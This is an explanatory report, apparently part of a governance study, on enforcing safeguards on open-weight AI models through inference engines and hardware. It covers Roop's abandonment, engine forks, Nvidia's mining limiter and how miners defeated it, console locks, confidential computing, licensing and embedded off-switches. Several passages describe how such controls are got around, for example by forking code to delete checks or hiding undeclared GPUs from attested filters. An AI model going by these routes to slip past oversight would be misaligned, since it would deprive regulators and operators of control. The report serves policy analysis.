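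No law required Sangwan to stop updating *Roop*. While he was taking a break in July and August 2023, another developer with permission to change the project added what Sangwan called a "problematic video" to its documentation, where it stayed for two weeks before someone alerted him. In a note at the top of *Roop*, he called this a complete breach of trust and wrote that he had neither the time nor the interest to oversee software with such ethical issues. He added that people could still use the program, but it would receive no more updates.

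Other developers kept working on the code. The changelog of *roop unleashed*, a fork by a developer with the username C0untFloyd, records version 3.5.0 on 8 January 2024, with automatic rotation of sideways faces and support for some virtual-reality video. Version 3.5.5 followed on 10 March with a rewritten live-camera mode. The fork had 362 forks of its own, and in June 2024 a user asked on the *roop-unleashed* page how to run it with ROCm, AMD's software for its GPUs. Another copy descended from a project called "nsfw-roop". The name suggests that somebody wanted to use the tool for what Sangwan's check was meant to block, although it does not prove what the code did. The owner archived that copy, *roop-cam Discussions*, on 22 May 2024. Archiving a project on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source code, makes it read-only but still lets visitors copy it.

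Ecosyste.ms lists about 30,500 stars (user bookmarks) and 6,900 forks for the original Roop in an undated count. These totals reflect interest over the project's whole life, so they do not show whether use fell after Sangwan left. Abandonment probably did make Roop harder to use, because programs like this depend on other software that keeps changing. An unmaintained version slowly becomes harder to install, and newcomers have to find out which fork still works. The forks removed much of that difficulty within months.

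GitHub can also remove a project outright, which is a stronger step than an author's withdrawal. Git, the system underneath GitHub, normally gives everyone who copies a project every earlier version as well as the current one. A removal takes down the most convenient source but leaves the copies on other people's computers and on other websites. For example, a copy of Sangwan's Stable Diffusion tool is on a private company's server outside GitHub.

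### Who controls the engines now

The engines that run language models are even easier to copy lawfully. llama.cpp and Ollama use the MIT licence, and vLLM uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code, as long as they include the licence text and copyright notices. The Apache licence also requires people to mark the files they have changed, grants them rights under the contributors' patents, and does not license the project's trademarks. Neither licence forbids any particular use. If maintainers added a misuse check, anyone could publish the same program without it, under a different name if necessary. Maintainers could put a stricter licence on future versions, but the versions already published would stay available on the old terms.

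The maintainers control the official name and the download most people find first, and they decide which changes to accept. One programmer, Georgi Gerganov, started llama.cpp and released it in March 2023. Its first description said that the aim was to run a model on a MacBook and that he had written it in an evening (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). On 20 February 2026, Gerganov's company GGML, named after the math library inside llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), the team would continue to spend all its time on llama.cpp and would keep "full autonomy" over it. Some of the project's main contributors already worked for Hugging Face.

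Ollama depends on this work. Its developers have written their own code for some newer models, but that code still relies on the GGML library. A check added to llama.cpp would not automatically reach Ollama's users, because Ollama's developers choose which parts of llama.cpp to include and could leave the check out. Developers of other programs built on llama.cpp could do the same, so several independent teams would have to agree to include the check for it to cover most casual users.

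Control of vLLM is more spread out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it, and since 2025 it has been a project of the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit under the Linux Foundation that also hosts the PyTorch machine-learning library. Maintainers from several companies and universities review changes. Some of those companies sell services based on vLLM, and their customers would notice a check that slowed the software or blocked legitimate requests.

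No maintainer of llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM appears to have publicly proposed building a misuse check into the engine, or to have refused a request for one. It is therefore unknown how they would respond to pressure from a government or an employer. Gerganov's team now has an employer, which may soon change owners.

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion but has not yet completed the purchase. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.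 Nvidia has promised to keep that software open.

If the deal closes, Nvidia would employ the lead developers of llama.cpp and own Hugging Face, the website where many people get their weights. It already holds the keys to the firmware on its GPUs. No company has had influence over all three before, and in principle Nvidia could use them together. Hugging Face could sign approved models, llama.cpp could check for the signature, and the GPU could be set not to run without it. HotHardware's *It's Official* quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as naming safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help Hugging Face improve.

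Nvidia has announced nothing that suggests a check of this kind. Huang promised to keep supporting every model builder and, according to DW, said developers would not need Nvidia chips to use the site. Fortune gives a commercial reason for the deal. Several of Nvidia's largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, are designing their own chips, which makes demand from users of open-weight models more valuable to Nvidia and any restriction on them more costly. Critics have raised a different danger. One told Fortune that Hugging Face would remain a gatekeeper but would have an unnatural incentive to favour Nvidia over its competitors. A safety check that happened to make rival chips or models harder to use would strengthen that complaint and probably increase the Justice Department's interest.

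### New models need new engine code

Maintainers have one means of control that the developers of the Stable Diffusion checker lacked, because an engine can run only the model architectures it has code for. The weights are tables of numbers, and the architecture specifies the order in which to combine them and the operations to perform between them. A GGUF file names its architecture in its metadata. llama.cpp looks up that name among the architectures it supports. If it finds the name, it builds the matching sequence of calculations, and otherwise it stops with an error.

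When a developer releases a model with a new design, people who use llama.cpp must wait for someone to write and test code that supports it. This work can be difficult, especially for models that use unusual number formats or split their calculations in new ways. The maintainers could refuse to accept the code for a model they considered dangerous, or accept it only with a check. Either decision would affect every casual user on the day of release, when interest is highest.

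The maintainers seldom have to do this work alone, though, and they cannot stop others from doing it. The *llama.cpp* project description attributes its support for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in the model's original compressed number format to a collaboration with Nvidia. Model developers have a strong reason to help, because a model that popular engines cannot run attracts few users. If the official project rejected the code, the model's developer could publish a fork that contained it. Microsoft similarly released a separate engine, built on llama.cpp's code, for its BitNet models, which store each weight in fewer than two bits.

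vLLM's maintainers have less of a hold still, because the program accepts model code from outside the project. It can also run many models from their definitions in transformers, Hugging Face's general library for AI models. Hugging Face describes transformers as the basic building block for defining models, in the same way that llama.cpp is for running them locally. A developer who supplies a compatible definition there can often reach vLLM users without asking vLLM's maintainers to write anything.

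Accepting the code together with a check would also fail, because the official version is open source. A fork could copy the new architecture code and delete the check, perhaps within hours if the two were separate. Maintainers could slow this down by tangling the two together, but that would make the program harder for them to maintain. They could make the check hard to remove only by keeping the architecture code secret, and then the engine would no longer be open source.

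Withholding engine code has almost no effect on models that are already public. Existing versions of the software include the code to run them and will keep working whatever the maintainers do next. Fine-tuned copies normally keep their parent's architecture, so they need no new code either. Users who stayed on an old version would miss later security fixes, faster calculations and support for new chips, and might eventually move to a fork that offered them. Withholding code could delay the use of a future model with an unfamiliar design by days or weeks, but only if the developer had not prepared the code in advance.

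### What a default changes for each user

The default in the official engine could matter a good deal for a compliant company. Replicate, which runs models for customers, added Stable Diffusion's safety checker to its hosted version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, according to its release notes. Nothing in the weights required this, but using an existing checker saves a company work. One update to vLLM could bring an equivalent check to many hosted services, though a separate program would work nearly as well, as it did at Replicate.

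Casual users would probably keep the check as long as it did not bother them. Stable Diffusion's checker sometimes returned a black image for an innocent request, which gave users a good reason to look for a version without the checker. That version then also served people whose requests were not innocent. A check that made fewer mistakes would give fewer people a reason to switch. Stability AI presented its checker partly as a service to users that removed pictures they might not want, and people are more likely to leave a default on if they want it for themselves.

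Nobody knows how much misuse the checker prevented. Rando and colleagues tested what it let through, and Hu and colleagues tested whether they could remove a watermark, but neither group counted how many users left the safeguards on or studied what those users would otherwise have made. The download figures from Hawkins and colleagues don't answer the question either, because Stability AI did not also release the model in 2022 with no checker, or with a better one, for comparison. The history of these tools is good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but it doesn't show whether having them on by default deterred many people from casual misuse or hardly any.

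Whether a safeguard is on by default makes almost no difference to someone who has the weights and is determined to avoid it. Such a person could get around Stable Diffusion's safeguards with a copy leaked before the checker existed, a one-line change to the program, or a short training run. If llama.cpp or vLLM added a check, the same person could run last month's version. Filtered training data and a watermark in the weights take more effort to undo, because the user has to train the model further instead of changing the software. The developer has to put both in place before publishing the weights.

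## What happened to locks on phones, consoles and graphics cards

The safeguards around Stable Diffusion were easy to remove because anyone could edit the program that contained them. Locks on phones, games consoles and graphics cards are harder to remove, because the manufacturer signs the lowest layers of the software and the owner doesn't have the signing key. The closest precedent for a check on AI models is the limiter that Nvidia put on its consumer graphics cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining.

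### Nvidia's limiter on mining

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, called miners, to help run it by solving numerical puzzles on their computers. Each puzzle took enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes, which GPUs are good at making. Early in 2021, a miner could earn about $15 a day from one RTX 3090, Nvidia's best consumer card (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, leaving few in shops for gamers.

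On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that the driver for its next graphics card, the RTX 3060, would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by around 50 per cent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, which had no display outputs.

Smith and Cutress pointed out that miners would have to crack only one driver to use it on every RTX 3060. Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo replied that the limiter did not depend on the driver alone. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes him describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's startup firmware that would prevent removal of the limiter. The handshake relied on signature checks, so a card would reject a modified driver.

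Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to tell apart from games and even from other kinds of computing, because it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, and memory speed limits how fast it runs (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*). Smith had not seen the limiter slow down anything else.

Nvidia undid its own lock on Ethereum mining within three weeks of the RTX 3060's launch. In March it gave developers and testers of early Windows versions a driver, 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* measured just under 22 million hashes per second with the previous driver and just under 42 million with the new one, with nothing else changed. Nvidia withdrew the driver and said it had accidentally included internal development code.

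Nvidia withdrew the driver too late, according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and anyone with a copy could keep using it because it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some other checks still worked. An unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day in profit. At its launch price of $329, which few buyers probably found during the shortage, it would have paid for itself in about 66 days.

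Nvidia could not fix this on cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. From mid-May 2021 the RTX 3060 came with startup firmware that blocked older drivers without the limiter. Later that month Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change did not affect cards people already owned. Those three models had been on sale for five to eight months, and their owners could have avoided a limiter by keeping their old drivers.

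Mining programs began to recover the lost speed in less than three months. 2Miners, which pools the work of many miners, tested the RTX 3080 Ti, a card that Nvidia sold only with the limiter. The card could do about 116 million hashes per second without the limiter and 64 million with it, a loss of 45 per cent. A new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the figure to 77–78 million on 15 August 2021, and another raised it to 83–85 million on 24 November. Six months after the limiter reached these cards, miners had recovered about two-fifths of the lost speed. Some also used the capacity that the limiter left idle to mine a second currency.

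NiceHash, a mining software company, announced on 7 May 2022 that it could fully remove Nvidia's limiter, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022), and NBMiner's developers followed the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the NiceHash program on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining rate rose from 77 million hashes per second to between 108 and 110 million. Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter, which NiceHash had not yet removed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported on 19 May that NiceHash had undone 90 per cent of that version's restriction.

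These programs ran on Nvidia's official drivers. NBMiner's developers told users to install a particular driver version and run the program with administrator rights, so miners did not need to forge a signature or replace the card's firmware. Changing or disguising a mining program can be enough to evade detection, according to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*.

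In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took about a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. According to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022), the group claimed to be selling a way around the limiter. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* quotes the group's demand that Nvidia remove the limiter from every card in the series or have its hardware files published. NiceHash fully removed the limiter about ten weeks later, but the timing alone does not show a connection.

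Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia removed its mining limiter in an ordinary driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal with a test on a smaller currency that uses nearly the same algorithm, in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second.

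The limiter was therefore fully effective on the RTX 3080 Ti for less than three months and partly effective for about eleven. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that it had still made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners. That seems fair, because a miner who bought a card in June 2021 lost a large part of the card's earnings during the months when mining paid best. By the time the limiter was fully removed, Tom's Hardware estimated that the same card earned about $3.50 a day and would need nearly a year to pay for itself. Nobody can say how many extra cards the limiter left for gamers, because the price of Ethereum was changing at the same time.

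### Phones and consoles that refuse unsigned software

Nvidia's limiter slowed only the workloads it detected as mining. The iPhone instead blocks any software without a signature that Apple accepts, so Apple has to protect its signing keys and the code that checks signatures rather than recognise forbidden programs.

A reader commenting on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* said that nobody had published a jailbreak, a way to run unapproved software, for a recent iPhone with a recent version of its operating system, despite wide interest and the glory it would bring. This is one person's remark rather than a test, and someone who found a jailbreak could keep it secret or sell it. Older iPhones had public jailbreaks for years, so Apple's lock became strong over several generations.

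The same commenter wrote that Apple's M-series chips also block software that Apple has not signed. That is too broad, because the M-series also powers MacBooks, where people compile and run llama.cpp themselves. Apple could presumably restrict its laptops as tightly as its phones, but it sells them as general-purpose computers. Customers who write software, including Nvidia's, would not accept such a restriction.

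The Xbox One has the best-documented record of these devices. Microsoft released it in November 2013, and for years it ran only officially signed games and approved older titles, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). A separate security processor checked each stage of startup before allowing it to run. The first code the processor ran, about 19 kilobytes, was in permanent read-only memory. Other protections isolated parts of memory from one another and added random delays that made it hard for an attacker to predict when a given instruction would run.

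Modders had broken Microsoft's previous console, the Xbox 360, by interfering with its reset signal, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the Xbox One's designers set out to block every attack of that kind. Pure Xbox (2026) notes that one of them, Tony Chen, explained their approach in a public talk in 2019. The lock remained unbroken for years afterward.

In March 2026, more than twelve years after the Xbox One's launch, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack he called Bliss. He could not see inside the chip, so he developed his own tools to observe it, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes. He then made the chip's supply voltage collapse for an instant at two exact moments during startup. The first collapse made the security processor skip the step that turns on memory protection. The second corrupted a copying operation, so the processor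 jumped to instructions Gaasedelen had supplied.

Each of these faults worked about once in 100 attempts, so both worked together about once in 10,000. He reached that rate only after finding the right timing, which took millions of runs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026). Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because the vulnerable code is permanent. However, the attack works only on the original console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as impractical for widespread use. TechSpot mentions speculation that a small add-on chip could automate it.

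The Xbox One is also an unusually successful case. Other consoles of its generation were hacked earlier, so console locks lasted much less time on average. The Xbox One's lock may have lasted twelve years partly because hackers had less interest in it. The console sold poorly, according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* (2026), so fewer owners were hoping to play games for free. But Microsoft's boasts about its security gave skilled hackers a reason to try. The lock held against hobbyists, pirates and independent researchers, but a government laboratory would have had little reason to attack it.

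### The conditions compared

| | Nvidia's mining limiter | iPhone | Xbox One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock present from the first unit? | Yes on the RTX 3060 and 3080 Ti, no on the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti | Yes on current models | Yes |
| One company controls hardware and software? | Partly: Nvidia controls the chip, firmware and driver, but not the programs | Yes | Yes |
| Needs an online service? | No | For apps and updates | For updates and online play |
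| Forbidden workload easy to recognise? | Yes, until miners disguised it | No need, because only signed software runs | No need, because only signed software runs |
| Money from removing the lock | About $5 a day from one unrestricted RTX 3060 in March 2021 | No daily income; fame, or a sale to a private buyer | Little; free games and fame |
| How long it held | Under 3 months in full, about 11 in part (RTX 3080 Ti) | No published break of recent models | More than 12 years |

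The two locks that lasted check for permission, while the one that failed quickly had to identify a forbidden activity. Financial incentives may also explain the difference, since miners had daily income at stake on every card and nobody earned a daily income from an unlocked Xbox. With so few cases, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

Billy Tallis, commenting under the article by Smith and Cutress, argued that Nvidia had more trouble working out when its lock should apply than making the lock secure. He said Intel's limits on running processors above their rated speed are far easier to enforce, because the hardware can measure its own speed. A chip can also measure how much memory it has or how many other cards it is connected to, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a model is dangerous.

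### Applying this to AI accelerators

Nvidia may already have tried to limit AI work by detecting it. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* describes a card that Nvidia designed to fit American export rules. Its specifications matched the ordinary RTX 5090, but Nvidia rated its AI performance 29 per cent lower. The report rests on one user of a Chinese forum, who said that the card locked itself after three seconds when it detected AI inference or mining, would not work alongside other cards, and apparently did not restrict generative AI. If this is accurate, the limiter did not affect the kind of AI that people download open-weight models for. HWCooling doubted that such a lock would last and expected that a properly signed driver without the restriction might leak, as one had in 2021.

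A later version of the card, the RTX 5090 D v2, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Jon Peddie Research says this makes it unsuitable for serious AI work. A missing memory chip is much harder to restore than a setting in a driver. But the smaller memory restricts every large model equally, including harmless ones, so it cannot help a regulator who wants to block only some of them.

A lock like the iPhone's would avoid the need for detection, but phones and consoles check programs, and a model's weights are data. If Nvidia signed approved inference engines and its chips refused everything else, an approved engine could still load any weights unless it checked them too. That check would require the authority to maintain a list of signed models, which is difficult. Nvidia would also have to approve programs from every researcher and company that writes its own. Wuebbling gave weather simulation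 and gene sequencing as examples of uses that customers had discovered themselves, which they could do because they did not need Nvidia's permission.

There is still a reasonable case that a lock could hold. Nvidia already signs its firmware, and it could build a check into a new generation of accelerators from the first unit. Under the GPU proposal, the check would go into the next version of CUDA, because newer GPUs tend to work only with recent versions. Nvidia's repair of May 2021 relied on the same idea and stopped owners of the new cards from using older drivers without the limiter. An expiring licence, which CNAS proposes for data-centre chips, would fix the other mistake of 2021, because a leaked driver would stop working once its licence ran out. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection against tampering.

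A lock on an accelerator might serve much of its purpose if it held until the chip was too slow to matter. The attack on the Xbox One came when newer consoles had largely replaced it. An attack also spreads slowly if someone has to open each machine and restart it thousands of times. A company with 10,000 locked accelerators could not easily unlock them that way, whereas miners could unlock any number of graphics cards by downloading a program.

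The argument that these locks fail starts with that program. Anyone who finds a flaw in the driver or its detection can publish a workaround for every chip of the same type, which casual users can install without understanding it. Less than two weeks after NiceHash completely defeated the second version of Nvidia's limiter, it had undone 90 per cent of the third. Such a lock also depends on many people avoiding mistakes for a long time. At Nvidia, one team mistakenly released the unrestricted driver, and a single break-in exposed the source code.

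A slowdown would also deter people running models much less than it deterred miners. Halving a miner's speed halves the income from the card, but the electricity bill may barely fall. Halving the speed of a language model makes its owner wait twice as long for an answer, which a determined weight holder would tolerate. The lock would therefore have to refuse the work completely, and a false positive would then block legitimate work. The weight holder could also use older GPUs without the lock. The GPU proposal acknowledges that clusters of them can run very large models, though less efficiently and at greater expense.

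### Where the comparison breaks down

The rewards for removing these locks differ from those for running a prohibited model. A miner's profit was easy to calculate, and thousands of people wanted the same bypass, so a company like NiceHash had a ready market for it. A person who wants an unrestricted chemistry assistant may need one working computer for a week. There could therefore be fewer attackers, and each might give up sooner and switch to unlocked hardware. A business that sold access to prohibited models would behave more like a miner, but it could face prosecution.

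The limiter protected Nvidia's sales by steering miners towards a separate product. It also reduced the chance that miners would sell huge numbers of used cards to gamers when the boom ended. Smith and Cutress noted that such sales had hurt Nvidia before. Nvidia abandoned the limiter when it no longer served a purpose. A lock on open-weight models would instead restrict the customers whose demand Nvidia wants to increase, so a government would probably have to require it and keep checking that it worked.

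The attackers would also be different. Gaasedelen was a researcher who presented his results openly, and most console hackers work in their spare time. The mechanisms that CNAS describes would have to withstand foreign companies and possibly states, which can pay for laboratories and have no reason to announce a success. The Xbox One went twelve years without a publicly known break, but that is weak evidence of how long a similar design would last against them. That record may also understate how well such a design would work against ordinary users, most of whom would never attempt an attack on that scale.

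Finally, a failed lock on a console costs its maker some game sales. Microsoft could tolerate a small number of hacked consoles, and Nvidia could consider its limiter useful even while miners recovered part of the speed. Whether partial success is good enough for AI models depends on the harm a regulator is trying to prevent. Making misuse less convenient for thousands of casual users could be worthwhile even if some get through, but a lock meant to stop one capable group from designing a biological weapon fails if that group gets a single unrestricted cluster.

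## Engineering studies and laboratory attacks on trusted accelerators

Nvidia's mining limiter had to withstand owners who wanted to remove it. The security hardware in Nvidia's data-centre chips has an easier task, because the owners usually want it to work. Most proposals for controlling AI chips start from this hardware, so it matters whom it was designed to protect and how well it has withstood laboratory attacks.

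### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia's confidential computing system lets customers run code on somebody else's machine while keeping the machine's operator from reading their data or altering their code. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the Hopper-generation H100 and H200, the newer B200, and the RTX Pro 6000 server card. *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the Rubin generation. Neither document mentions the GeForce cards that gamers and many hobbyists own.

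At first the system protected only one GPU at a time, which is not enough for the largest models. Ansari still described it as limited to one GPU in April 2026, but Nvidia now supports protecting several GPUs at once on the H100, H200 and B200. Nvidia says a mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs together is generally available.

The GPU depends on the computer's main processor. An Intel or AMD server chip creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that someone in full control of the operating system sees only scrambled data. Nvidia has published little about how the GPU works with this virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 separate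 keys from it, which they use to encrypt or sign their traffic. The GPU then decrypts the weights into a protected region of its own memory, because it can only calculate with unencrypted numbers.

A firewall blocks access to that region and to most of the card's control settings. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 4.2 million positions in the address range through which the host controls the card. With the protection on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what those positions do. Some labels on the commands also travelled unencrypted, which could let a hostile operator repeat, reorder or drop commands. Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that CUDA uses, because Nvidia keeps that code closed.

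The GPU's attestation report has 64 records, each holding the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block of data identifies the driver and the card's startup firmware. The GPU signs the report with a key that it derives partly from a secret fused into the chip at the factory. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service whether any has been revoked, and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values. This is consistent with the forum developer's reading that the report does not identify the inference engine or the model.

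The system protects the customer from the operator. Its designers assume that an attacker may control the host's operating system, watch the connection to the GPU, replace the card's firmware or pull the card out. They do not guarantee that the service will stay available, since an operator can always switch the machine off. Their protections also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

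Confidential computing is also optional. The operator turns it on with a setting that takes effect when the GPU next resets. When it is off, the chip runs any model without reporting anything to anyone, so someone can run an open-weight model in private without having to defeat the protection.

### What a willing operator can prove

Nvidia sells the technology partly to companies that want to keep their models secret, and one of its guides covers running proprietary models on machines that a customer hosts. The technology also has a commercial use for models whose weights are already public. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller company Tinfoil have designed AI services in which the user's app checks an attestation report before it sends any text. This lets the company prove to its customers that it can't read their conversations.

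Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes using the same technology for regulation. Z wrote the report as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. A regulator could require the software inside the protected machine to pass every prompt through a safety filter, check the user's permissions and write a summary to a log that shows any later change. An auditor could then confirm remotely that this exact software was running, without reading anyone's chats.

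The most practical way for trusted hardware to restrict open-weight models is probably to let a host that serves one to paying customers prove that every request passes through a filter. A plain vLLM server cannot prove this, because its operator could secretly delete the filter. In addition to the GPU's report, the virtual machine would have to measure the engine, the filter and the weights, because the operator could change anything left unmeasured. The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's design, heavily emphasised such gaps, including unmeasured start-up options and environment variables. Gloria Z adds that a careless method of fingerprinting weights, for instance one that runs too early in loading so as to allow for quantisation, could give two very different models the same fingerprint.

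A valid report also covers only the machine that produced it. The operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no filter, and neither machine could detect the other. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1 per cent of that capacity, it would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. This example concerns training, which requires a large total number of operations. An operator running a finished model has no such threshold to reach and could use one undeclared GPU to answer prohibited questions almost immediately.

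Power readings, surprise challenges and recalculation of randomly chosen jobs could narrow the gap, but Gloria Z lists it among the problems that have no settled solution. Trust in the chip makers is another. Anyone with access to a vendor's certification keys could produce valid reports for software that never ran on any chip, and rival governments would find that risk hard to accept. Gloria Z is still optimistic, because commercial demand for private AI gives companies a reason to repair many of the faults, and open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could let outsiders inspect the most important parts.

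### Chips that need permission

Confidential computing lets a chip report on itself, but an operating licence would also limit its use. Ansari describes a version from the research institute RAND called Offline Licensing, in which a GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. A chip that had been producing 50 words a second would then take two seconds per word. The scheme is offline because the chip checks the licence's signature itself, without a live connection. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of its processors.

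A licence of this kind could limit how long a chip works and how much it computes by setting maximums for the operations, memory accesses and power use that the H100 already counts. This would be the cheapest option because the counters already exist, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. The counters also don't record which model the operations belong to.

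Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that would be much harder to bypass. Instead of one security processor, the chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some simple but necessary part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
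2. The owner passes that number to a licensing authority, which signs it if it approves.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
4. Every operation that the block lets through lowers the allowance. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence, as the nonce does in attestation. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, since a few broken parts would make the chip's results wrong. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

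The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is:

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for each block to also resist voltage tampering and avoid leaking information through its power use, as bank card chips do. But even blocks three times as large would occupy only 1.5 per cent of the chip, so the design work is likely to be harder than finding the space. Nobody has manufactured or attacked such a chip. The authority's signing key would also become a target. Anyone who stole it could unlock every chip, and destroying all copies would permanently disable every chip. Petrie suggests requiring several parties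 to sign together and keeping backups in different places.

Embedded off-switches could limit the amount and duration of computing, and also its location if the authority refused to renew the licence of any chip whose location couldn't be verified. They could not identify a model, because a block that controls an adder receives only the numbers passing through it. Petrie leaves licences for specific model weights to future work.

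FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) comes closest to distinguishing between models. Petrie and other researchers developed the design, in which a second chip, the guarantee processor, sits with the accelerator in a sealed enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that go in and out. According to Ansari, it could count operations, record fingerprints of training data, and verify claims about a model and the conditions in which it runs. If it detected an intrusion, it would erase its secrets, and it could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

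The weights have to pass through the guarantee processor on their way into the accelerator, so the processor could in principle compare them with a list of approved models. The sealed enclosure would make the list harder to bypass, but somebody would still have to approve every derivative model. The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator down. Its designers were confident that some version would work but expected early ones to fall short on security. They doubted that chips would ever check compliance fully automatically, partly because governments would see such checks as a violation of their sovereignty.

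Gloria Z mentions a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits, which could run no other model. Such a chip would identify its model perfectly, but companies replace their models too often to want one. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof can show that a given model produced a given answer without revealing the model. However, these proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, and someone running a model in private does not have to prove anything to anyone.

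### How ready the designs are

Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware controls into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated each on a four-step scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- *Currently deployable* means that a working prototype or product exists.
- *Near-term* means that the control needs engineering but no basic research.
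- *Requires R&D* means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- *Speculative* means that it is a concept without a clear way to build it.

Ansari gave some controls two ratings because they come in easier and harder versions. The controls rated deployable include cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls and a cloud provider's power to suspend an account. Licence checks that build on existing commercial security hardware are near-term. On-chip counting of operations, off-switches, remote disablement, FlexHEG and any licence check meant to withstand a government with physical access all require R&D. Requiring several governments to sign before a training run can start is rated speculative.

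The deployable controls are mostly those that rely on somebody other than the chip's owner, while the rest mostly act against the owner. A cloud provider can suspend a customer today because the provider holds the machine. Controls that would bind the person holding the machine are near-term at best, and the versions built to resist that person all need research first.

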